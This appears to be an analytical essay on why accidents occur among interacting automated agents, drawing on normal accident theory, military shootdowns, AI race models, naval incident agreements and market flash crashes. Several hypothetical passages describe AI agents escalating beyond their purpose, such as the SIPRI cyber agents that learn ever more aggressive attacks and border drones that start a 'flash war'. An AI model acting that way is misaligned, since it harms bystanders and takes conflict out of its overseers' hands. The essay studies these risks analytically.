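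In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared normal accident theory with high reliability theory by examining accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. The military organisation he studied had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, but he still found normal accident theory the better explanation. He added two reasons for failure: decision-makers had limited time and understanding, and parts of the organisation protected their own interests. As a result, training suffered, and people often learned the wrong lessons from accidents or learned nothing.

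Sagan's comparison is hard evidence that a strong safety culture isn't enough. It doesn't show how likely a disaster was, because none of these events led to an accidental nuclear war. Supporters of high-reliability theory could attribute that to the safeguards, and supporters of Perrow to luck.

### Whether the theory can be tested

A more general objection is that no evidence could refute Perrow's theory. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs for decades without a disaster, one can say that its accident hasn't happened yet, or that it was never tightly coupled, as Dulac and colleagues say of air traffic control. Accidents with an obvious cause don't count against the theory either. Perrow says Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill weren't true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

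The objection is fair when people classify a system after they know its accident record. If they classify it beforehand, the theory makes a prediction that could be wrong. Perrow cites a study by Frederick Wolf and Ernest Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported his theory. Perrow also revised his view after 1 January 2000. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off failures around the world. Many small failures occurred, but they stayed isolated. Repairs had helped, but Perrow also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

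An accident that is inevitable in the long run may still be rare. If a system has a constant chance p of an accident each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows, for any p above zero. Over 50 years, a yearly chance of 1 per cent gives a 39 per cent chance of an accident, while a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent gives about half of 1 per cent. Better agents could therefore make accidents a hundred times rarer without contradicting Perrow's claim that they are inevitable.

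### Accidents without a broken part

Perrow's account begins with things that fail. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that this leaves out accidents in which everything works as its designers intended. She, Dulac and Marais give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed even though its legs and software both did what their specifications required. The legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, and the software treated that signal as a landing and turned off the engines.

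Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Engineers decide what must never happen, such as two aircraft coming closer than a minimum distance, and then design the equipment, rules and supervision that enforce the limit. An accident happens when those controls are inadequate. Every controller, whether a person or a program, needs an accurate model of what it controls and feedback to keep that model up to date.

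The structure of the system explains several accidents better than a list of broken parts does. The operators at Three Mile Island ran the plant wrongly believing that the relief valve was closed. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance device did not check whether the crew was following its advice.

Controls can also weaken while every part keeps working. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its own water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the ministries responsible. Dulac and colleagues say that trouble often starts when one part of a system changes and the others don't adjust. Software agents are especially vulnerable. If a company updates its delivery drones to give way later than before, every other drone in the area has an outdated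 model of how they behave.

Leveson's account is more hopeful than Perrow's, because people can repair a missing feedback link. But it is open to a similar objection. Investigators can describe almost any accident as a loss of control once they know what happened, so explaining past cases well doesn't show that the method prevents future ones. A fair test would compare accident rates in similar systems designed with and without the method.

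### The Patriot shootdowns

At the beginning of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot air-defence systems shot down friendly aircraft. The Patriot crews and the pilots were on the same side, so these were cases of miscoordination. Several of the explanations above apply to them. Perrow's theory would explain them by the complex software and the short time available to correct a mistake, while high-reliability researchers would look at the crews' experience and how the army learned from errors.

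In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both explanations start too late, after the army has put the system into service. He traces military software accidents back to the way armed forces buy software. They usually follow a waterfall process, in which officials set the requirements, contractors design and build the software, and users have little say until the final tests. By then, changing the basic design costs too much. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of decisions relevant to safety come at the concept stage.

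John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, tested an early Patriot control panel and found it so sensitive that an insect could have changed the settings by landing on it. The army had already spent the money, so it issued the panel to soldiers anyway.

A deadlier failure came in 1991, when a Patriot battery did not intercept a missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran, which made the tracking less accurate. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that this wasn't a normal accident, because people understood the cause and had a remedy.

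His other cases include the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. As a contrast, Ding describes how developers revised software for the 2021 Kabul airlift in short cycles with help from its users. Four cases can show how a buying process leads to accidents but not how often, and Ding doesn't claim that human error played no part.

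His finding partly supports the structural view. More skilful Patriot crews would still have had a poor interface and a faulty clock. But if the damage comes from choices that officials can make differently, accidents like these are not inevitable.

People without automated weapons make similar mistakes. In 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, in clear weather, after challenging them by radio and flying past them once. In a study that Perrow praises, Scott Snook traced the shootdown to many small mistakes, false assumptions and poor connections between military units.

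Automation changes how much damage a failure can do before someone intervenes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) relates a system's potential for damage to how dangerous its task is and how long a failure lasts before it is corrected. A person who must approve each shot can stop the weapon after the first mistake, while a person who only supervises has to notice the mistake, understand it and act. A weapon without supervision could keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type might fail in the same way at once. Scharre accepts that better testing and training would make such failures rarer but doesn't think they can eliminate them.

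### More agents, more combinations

Adding agents to a system multiplies the ways they can affect each other. N agents can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of possible groups of three grows even faster. The last column of this table gives the number of pairs if each agent deals with only four others.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three | Pairs with four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|
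| 10 | 45 | 120 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 2,000 |

If every pair of agents had the same small chance of a harmful interaction each day, going from 10 agents to 1,000 would produce 11,100 times as many accidents, or 111 times as many per agent. To keep the total constant, each pair's chance of a harmful interaction would have to fall by a factor of 11,100.

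The number of combinations also limits testing. An engineer could test all 45 pairs of ten different agents in an afternoon, but nobody could test all 166 million groups of three among 1,000 agents, and the accidents Perrow describes typically involve more than two failures. If all 1,000 agents were copies of one program, there would be fewer kinds of pairs to test, though the agents' circumstances would still vary.

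These figures are upper limits, because most agents never meet. Restricting each of the 1,000 agents to four neighbours removes more than 99 per cent of the pairs, and the number of pairs then grows in proportion to the number of agents. Air traffic control gets a similar benefit from sectors and lanes, without needing more skilled pilots. The benefit disappears if agents that never meet still depend on a shared resource. A thousand agents that write to one database can all affect each other through it, even if they never exchange messages.

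### Whether more capable agents would understand the system

The operators at Three Mile Island couldn't make sense of what their plant was doing, although their instruments showed the evidence they needed. The pressure was falling while the pressuriser level rose. The temperature in the drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and an emergency procedure stated that 200°F meant an open valve. The operators discounted the reading because the pipe usually ran hot. A program that checked every instrument against a physical model of the plant could plausibly have found the leak within minutes, and 100 alarms wouldn't have overloaded it.

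The case for inevitable accidents has a serious weakness, because it assumes human operators. Perrow defines complexity partly by what people fail to understand, so a system that is complex for a human crew may be fairly simple for a more capable agent. Coupling depends on the operator too, because a failure that spreads in ten seconds leaves a person no time to respond but gives plenty to a program that can act in a tenth of a second. Software could also ease the conflict between central and local control, since one program can monitor a whole plant and each valve in it.

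Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous systems follow their programming and can't use common sense when something unexpected happens. In a footnote, he accepted that a future general AI might adapt to new situations, though he expected it to bring other, perhaps more serious problems. AI agents that revise their plans as they work are already less rigid than the systems he described, so his argument from rigidity is now weaker.

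Unlike a power plant, other agents change their behaviour when someone learns to predict them. Suppose two drones approach a gap that is wide enough for only one. Each should wait if it expects the other to go, and go if it expects the other to wait. If both get better at prediction, each has to predict a drone that is also better at predicting it, so neither's forecasts necessarily improve. Two identical drones with the same information may both decide to go. A fixed tie-break, like the one TCAS uses, would prevent this.

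Updates make the system harder to understand. If 1,000 agents each receive one update a month, about 33 change every day, and each change may make other agents' expectations wrong. An agent that understood the whole system on Monday could be mistaken about parts of it by Tuesday. More capable agents might notice changes sooner, but the changes would also be harder to anticipate if the agents had more ways to act.

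Perrow's reading of history suggests another obstacle: owners may use better control to run a system with less slack. If more capable drones can pass within 10 metres of each other as safely as older ones did at 100, their owner can fit far more of them into the same airspace, but a failure in one will then leave its neighbours much less time to react. Perrow says the American electricity industry made a similar trade when it adopted a reactor design from the navy. The naval reactors were small and fairly safe, but because larger plants produced cheaper power, the industry scaled them up to a size he considered unsafe.

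## The case that rivalry between agents sets the accident rate

Owners have a stronger reason to reduce safety margins when a competitor is gaining on them. Suppose two delivery firms keep their drones 100 metres apart, and new software would let the drones fly just as safely at 50. One firm cuts the gap to 30 to deliver more parcels an hour, and the other follows because it is losing customers. Both firms now have more crashes than before, even though the software is better.

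On this view, the accident rate depends mainly on how much risk competitors will accept to stay ahead. The argument is strongest in war, where one side gains directly when the other side's machines fail.

### Systems that have an enemy

Scharre argues that normal accidents can happen in more ways in a military system because it has opponents who want it to fail, whereas everyone who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely.

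Opponents look for weaknesses. They may break into a system's software or send it false data, but they can also do damage just by watching what it does and exploiting the patterns, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. Fixed conventions are vulnerable to this because they make behaviour predictable. The tie-break rule in TCAS keeps two airliners apart because each can count on the other to follow it, but an enemy could use the rule to predict what an aircraft will do and exploit it.

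Rivals therefore have a reason to hide how their systems behave, which makes it hard to test the systems together. Two armies could each test their own drones for years and still not know how the fleets would react to each other until they met in a crisis. Companies have a milder version of this problem. According to an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, no framework requires or enables AI laboratories to evaluate what happens when their agents interact.

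Rivalry also leaves less time to check. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack, but he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction instead. The alarm was false and had been triggered by sunlight reflected off clouds.

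The technical error could have happened without a rivalry. It was dangerous because Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to respond to a real attack. They had a hotline to Washington, but, as Scharre notes, they could have learned little from an American denial, since the Americans would also have denied a real launch. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

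A capable agent in Petrov's place might also have noticed that five missiles were too few for a real first strike, but it would still have had to decide within minutes and without being able to trust its opponent's word.

### Random faults and selected faults

The chance that an agent fails to resolve an encounter is an average over many situations:

average failure probability = Σ w(i) × f(i)

Here w(i) is the share of encounters of type i, and f(i) is the chance of failure in an encounter of that type. Nobody chooses the shares in ordinary traffic, but an opponent can, and will pick the type with the highest chance of failure.

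Suppose a drone always swerves the wrong way in a situation that comes up in one encounter out of a million. A fleet with 1,000 encounters a day will have this failure about once every 1,000 days. Suppose also that an opponent has a copy of the drone's software and runs a million random encounters in simulation. The opponent has about a 63 per cent chance of finding the fault (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000). If it can then stage that situation ten times a day, it will cause as many failures in one day as would happen by chance in about 27 years.

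A safer drone makes the search longer. The table gives the opponent's chance of finding the fault.

| Simulated encounters | Fault appears once in a million | Fault appears once in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | More than 99.9% | 63% |

Making the fault ten times rarer cuts random failures by 90 per cent, but an opponent searching for the fault at random can cancel that improvement by running ten times as many simulations. A more capable opponent could find it faster by starting from near misses and varying them until one became a collision.

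The opponent needs an accurate simulation and must be able to recreate the situation in the real world. If the fault appears only in freezing fog at dusk, the opponent has to wait for those conditions.

Rare faults can also cause accidents without an opponent if there is enough activity. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, giving the batteries potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The failure rate per observation was tiny, but two of the Patriots' 11 engagements (18 per cent) were shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

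Rivals can also cause accidents they don't want by exploiting each other. Suppose a taxi company learns that its competitor's driverless cars always brake when another car cuts in. Its own cars start cutting in, a little closer each month, until one cuts in on a wet road and the competitor's car can't stop in time.

### Flash wars and circuit breakers

Scharre's best-known example of rival machines interacting is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped drive prices down within minutes. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warned of a "flash war", in which military machines would similarly escalate a conflict before people could stop them.

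Suppose two countries' drones are patrolling the same border. One drone switches to a more precise radar because it has lost track of the other. The second drone classifies this as preparation to fire and jams the radar. The first is instructed to treat jamming as an attack, so it calls in support, and the other side's drones respond to the new arrivals. Within a few seconds the drones are shooting, even though each has followed its instructions.

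Stock exchanges limit this kind of damage with circuit breakers, which stop trading when a price moves too quickly. Scharre reports that more than 1,000 of them tripped across several exchanges on one day in August 2015. Circuit breakers work because the exchange controls where the programs trade and can refuse every order at once, so no trader gives up an advantage by stopping.

Nobody can make both sides in a battle pause their drones. If one side pauses alone, the other can use the pause to attack. Each army can limit its own drones, and Scharre says armies will have to, but making a drone wait for human approval puts an army at a disadvantage if the enemy's drones don't wait.

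Control over the place where agents interact therefore matters for civilian agents too. A company could freeze all the agents that edit its files, and an air traffic authority could order every delivery drone in a city to land. No one could stop all the software agents working across the open internet for thousands of owners.

### A model of the race

Owners can also compromise safety before their agents interact, by releasing them too early. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

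Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

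The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

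s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Armstrong and his co-authors derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster under these formulas for a few cases.

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
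| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability range doubled to µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous because a leader that sees a close second will take fewer precautions.

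The model also supports the claim that rivalry, rather than ability, sets the accident rate. Only differences between scores decide who wins, so adding the same amount to every team's capability doesn't change the rate. The risk falls when capability differences become large compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

But this result depends on the assumption that capability affects only speed. If more skilled teams could also build safer systems without slowing down, making every team more skilled would reduce the risk. Nobody can measure µ for a real industry, so the percentages show the direction of each effect but not how likely a disaster is. Armstrong and his co-authors note that a more realistic model could have different levels of enmity between different teams, or let the race unfold over time.

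People seem to respond to what a competitor does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

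The researchers had expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

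Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. The unsafe player also bore the risk alone, while a collision between agents may hurt both sides or a bystander.

### Whether a shared danger restrains rivals

Rivals may hold back if an accident would ruin them both. In the Armstrong model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms observe each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

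When this risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, the firms hold back because racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Suppose that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, and that profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 5 per cent if both held back to the pace of safety research. Both firms are then better off holding back together if the risk is more than 5 per cent, the yearly growth they would give up. Even above that level, they may race if each expects the other to.

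Openness has opposite effects in the two models. In the one-off race, knowing a rival's capability usually raises the risk of an accident. In the model where firms can respond to each other, visible progress encourages restraint, because a firm that speeds up will soon see its rival do the same. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, since one can build a large lead before the other reacts.

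*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, rivals race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hit both of them and so cancels out when they decide whether to move first. The papers disagree about whether holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. Restraint achieves little if the rival will race regardless, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the rival's choice isn't fixed and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

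Even on the hopeful account, shared danger prevents only some accidents. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back because a disaster would destroy their own profits. But when two delivery drones collide, each firm loses only one drone, while the person underneath may suffer far more. Small, frequent accidents like this could continue for years without giving either firm a reason to slow down, unless the law made the firms pay for the damage.

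### Rules that rivals agreed at sea

The American and Soviet navies reduced dangerous encounters while remaining enemies. In the 1960s, their ships bumped each other on purpose, and their aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes near the American carrier Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew.

The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it required ships to use recognised signals when manoeuvring near each other and banned simulated attacks. Ships following the other navy had to keep a safe distance. The navies had to report incidents through their attachés in each other's capitals, and they met every year to review the agreement.

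Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents between American and Soviet forces at sea fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the countries' 1972 agreement. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. The annual figures don't account for the number of encounters, and relations between the two countries had also improved by 1972, so the agreement may not have caused the whole fall.

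The yearly meetings gave each side a way to complain. In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the agreement several times around the USS Harlan County. The US Navy considered postponing that year's review, but a legal adviser argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them, and that the Americans had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

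The agreement made incidents rarer but didn't end them. *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's history of these encounters, lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the American navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to a review by Bogart. In February 2017, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter at more than 500 knots.

Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China, partly because he thought the conditions for one were missing. Both Cold War navies wanted freedom to sail the world's oceans, but China and the United States disagreed about what foreign warships could do near the Chinese coast. The 1972 agreement also covered navies, while most of the Chinese vessels that harassed American ships were fishing or cargo boats or belonged to civilian agencies. Rules for agents could leave a similar gap if they covered military drones but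 government contractors operated the drones that caused trouble.

Writing rules for machines would reopen an old dispute between the Soviets, who wanted fixed minimum distances, and the Americans, who preferred general rules of conduct. Moss suggests in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that fixed distances may now make sense, because radar and satellite positioning make them easy to measure. They would also suit software, which can keep 500 metres away more easily than it can interpret "well clear". But an opponent could exploit a fixed limit by repeatedly sending its drones to 501 metres.

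The United States and China have begun to discuss rules for AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Another difficulty resembles the one Petrov faced. If one country's AI agents accidentally got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it wasn't attacking, wrote the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

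Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement could help prevent a flash war if both sides keep to it. But neither country can easily check whether a person or a program approved the other's attack, whereas it can photograph a ship that comes too close. The agreement also might not cover a small clash between patrol drones until the clash had grown into a major operation.

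Deterrence depends on similar conditions. A threat to retaliate works only if the victim can tell who attacked and the attacker believes the victim will respond. A country that can't trace a software attack may do nothing or retaliate against the wrong opponent.

### Whether defenders can find faults first

An opponent and the maker can both search for faults in simulation, but the maker also has the source code, can start before the product is on sale, and can protect every copy with one correction. If more capable agents make the search easier for both sides, the maker may gain more.

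The size of the difference depends on the number of faults. If a drone's one-in-a-million chance of failure in each encounter comes from a single fault, a maker that tests ten million random encounters will almost certainly find the fault and can then fix it. If the same chance comes from 1,000 different faults, each of which appears once in a billion encounters, the same testing will find about ten of them and leave 990. An opponent that runs its own ten million encounters can expect to find about ten of those 990, and it can use any one of them to make the drone fail.

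A drone maker could do better by removing whole classes of fault, for example by limiting what the drone can do near other aircraft. It also has to get fixes to customers in time, as the Patriot failure at Dhahran showed.

Defenders may also switch from looking for faults in their own systems to attacking their opponents. SIPRI describes a hypothetical scenario in which two states use AI agents for cyber attack and defence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into the network, and the defending agent learns that active defence works better than passive defence, so each escalates in response to the other. The scenario implies that a more capable defender reduces accidents only if its owner restricts it to repairing and protecting its own systems.

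## Does greater speed lower or raise the number of collisions?

Agents that are not in conflict still have to avoid colliding with each other. If all of them become faster, they can react sooner, but they also meet more often. Which effect is larger depends on whether the agents think faster, move faster or both.

### How often moving agents meet

Suppose drones cross a city at one height, flying in straight lines in random directions. Count an encounter whenever two of them would pass within a safety distance d of each other if neither adjusted. To find how many encounters one drone has, treat the others as standing still while it flies past them at the relative speed v. In an hour it sweeps a strip of length v and width 2d, since it meets drones up to a distance d on either side. With ρ drones per square kilometre,

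encounters per drone per hour = 2 × d × ρ × v

This is the two-dimensional version of the gas equation that *An Orbital House of Cards* applies to satellites. If 200 drones share 100 km², the density ρ is 2 drones per km². With a safety distance of 0.05 km and a relative speed of 50 km/h, each drone has 2 × 0.05 × 2 × 50 = 10 encounters an hour. The fleet has 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 encounters an hour, where we divide by 2 because each encounter involves two drones.

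At ten times the speed, each drone has 100 encounters an hour and the fleet has 10,000. Each drone also covers ten times the distance, so the number of encounters per kilometre stays the same. Drones that fly equally fast in random directions have an average relative speed of 4/π, or about 1.27, times their own speed. At an average relative speed of 50 km/h, each drone therefore flies at about 39 km/h and has an encounter roughly every 4 km, the same as it would at 390 km/h.

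The total also depends on what the owner does with the time saved. Each flight takes a tenth of the time, so an owner who makes only the same deliveries as before needs 20 drones in the air instead of 200.

| | Original speed | Ten times faster, same number in the air | Ten times faster, same deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in the air | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Encounters per drone per hour | 10 | 100 | 10 |
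| Encounters per hour in all | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Deliveries, relative | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Encounters per delivery, relative | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

At the higher speed, the drones have a tenth as many encounters if their owner accepts the same amount of work, but ten times as many if the owner fills the spare capacity with new orders. That increase is enough to cancel out a tenfold improvement in how well the drones avoid each other.

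The model assumes that drones fly in random directions, which is close to the worst way to organise traffic. If every drone in a lane flies the same way at the same speed, their relative speed is zero and they never meet. They do meet if their speeds differ. A drone flying at 390 km/h in a lane of drones flying at 39 km/h approaches them at 351 km/h, so the years in which fast and slow models share a lane could be worse than the years before or after.

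### Faster thought and faster movement

A drone that has to stop covers some distance before it starts to brake and some more while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

Here v is speed, t is reaction time and a is deceleration. Thinking faster shortens t, which reduces only the first term. The table assumes a drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, with a baseline speed of 10 metres per second and a baseline reaction time of one second.

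| | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drone | 10 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| Thinks ten times faster | 1 m | 10 m | 11 m |
| Moves ten times faster | 100 m | 1,000 m | 1,100 m |
| Does both | 10 m | 1,000 m | 1,010 m |

Quicker thinking nearly halves the stopping distance at the original speed, but at ten times that speed it saves only 90 metres out of 1,100. If the safety distance has to grow in line with the stopping distance, faster movement also increases both v and d in the encounter model. Each collision also does more harm, because impact energy rises with the square of the speed.

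Fast reactions help a drone more when it swerves than when it stops. Moving 5 metres sideways at an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes about 1.4 seconds, whatever the forward speed. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the drone needs about 15 metres of warning at 10 metres per second. At 100 metres per second it needs about 150 metres, far less than it needs to stop. But two drones can swerve into each other, so this only works if they have some way of choosing opposite sides, as airliners do.

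Software agents don't have to brake, and when they think faster they usually act faster too. Suppose one of the coding agents sharing a settings file opens a copy and saves it h hours later, while the others save changes at random times, on average λ times an hour. The chance that another agent saves in the meantime is 1 − e^(−λh).

If an agent works on its copy of a file for six minutes and other agents save the file twice an hour, the chance of a clash is 18 per cent. If this agent alone becomes ten times faster, it holds its copy for 36 seconds and the chance drops to 2 per cent. If every agent becomes ten times faster, the others save 20 times an hour and the chance returns to 18 per cent. Because the agents also make ten times as many edits an hour, there are ten times as many clashes, and a person has a tenth of the time to notice each one. A lock that lets only one agent at a time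 edit the file would prevent these clashes at any speed.

### Corrections that arrive late

Speed also affects whether agents settle down after a disturbance. Suppose a drone follows another and tries to keep a gap of 50 metres. When the gap is wrong by x metres, the drone closes the error at k × x metres per second, where k is the gain, a measure of how strongly it reacts. Its information and its response take time, so at any moment it is correcting the error of τ seconds ago:

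rate of change of x at time t = −k × x(t − τ)

This loop settles only if k × τ is less than π/2 (about 1.57). Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

The limit is the case in between, where the error swings back and forth forever at the same size. This happens when the delay τ is a quarter of a full swing. The drone is then still responding to the largest error when the gap is exactly right, so it pushes hardest at that moment and overshoots by the same amount on the other side. If the swing has an angular frequency ω, a quarter of a swing lasts π/(2ω) seconds, so τ = π/(2ω). The push matches the speed of the swing only if k = ω, which gives k × τ = π/2.

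Faster thinking shortens only part of the delay. If the drone needs 1 second to think and 0.5 seconds to measure the gap and move its controls, the highest stable gain is about 1.05 per second. Thinking ten times faster cuts the delay from 1.5 to 0.6 seconds, which raises the limit about two and a half times, to 2.6 per second. An engineer who assumed a tenfold improvement and raised the gain from 0.5 to 5 would make a stable drone (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75) unstable (5 × 0.6 = 3).

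Trading programs have a similar problem with old information. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of American share trading and compares when each trade happened with when it was reported to the whole market. The delays vary, and some trades that happened one after another are reported at the same instant. A program that responds to such a report within a thousandth of a second may still be acting on outdated information.

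A formula with one gain and one fixed delay explains why an agent's quick reaction can be harmful when the information it reacts to is delayed. Real markets don't follow such a simple formula, so its π/2 threshold doesn't apply to them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began when a trader used an unusually simple program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the regulators' joint report. Drum (2010) puts the sale at about $4 billion.

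A rule like that sells faster whenever others trade more, even if they are only passing the same contracts among themselves, and nothing in it slows the selling as the price falls. In terms of the drone example, the program never corrected the error, and it added to the error faster when the programs around it traded faster.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., or about 45 a second. The algorithm and other sellers who wanted to change their holdings, rather than just trade in and out, sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, while comparable buyers bought about 50,000. Standing orders to buy the main fund that tracks the same index had fallen to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of that morning's level.

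At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The algorithm kept selling as prices rose, until 2:51.

The program sold in the same way before and after the pause, but the market absorbed the later sales without collapsing. So the size of the sale was not enough on its own to cause the crash. How fast buyers could respond also mattered, and the five-second pause gave them enough time to cancel old orders and place new ones. The timing is consistent with the pause causing the recovery, but a single episode can't show that it did, since prices might have turned anyway.

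### Crashes too fast for people

Much shorter crashes happen far more often. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) describes a study in which Neil Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond. They counted a fall if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and lost at least 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 extreme events, more than ten per trading day across all the shares examined. Each was over before a person could have understood it and intervened.

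*Modeling systemic risks* suggests that these small fractures might build up to a large crash, since the market's overall volatility seemed to rise with their cumulative number. This evidence is weak because a cumulative number can only rise, so it will appear to move with anything else that rose over those years. The period also includes the 2008 financial crisis.

*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, a later study, points to market stress as part of the explanation. It found 5,529 ultrafast events in 2007 and 2008. They were most common in financial companies, which averaged 33 each, compared with 14 in the energy sector. Morgan Stanley alone had 717. Trading programs were presumably just as fast in other sectors, so speed can't account for the difference. The events also came in clusters. On 10 December 2008, eight shares had one within the same second, on several exchanges.

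### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital made an ordinary software mistake that took effect at machine speed. The account below comes from the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had updated the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. The program ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. That server still held an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The old function was meant to split a large order into small ones and stop once the large order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been bought or sold, and hadn't tested the old function again.

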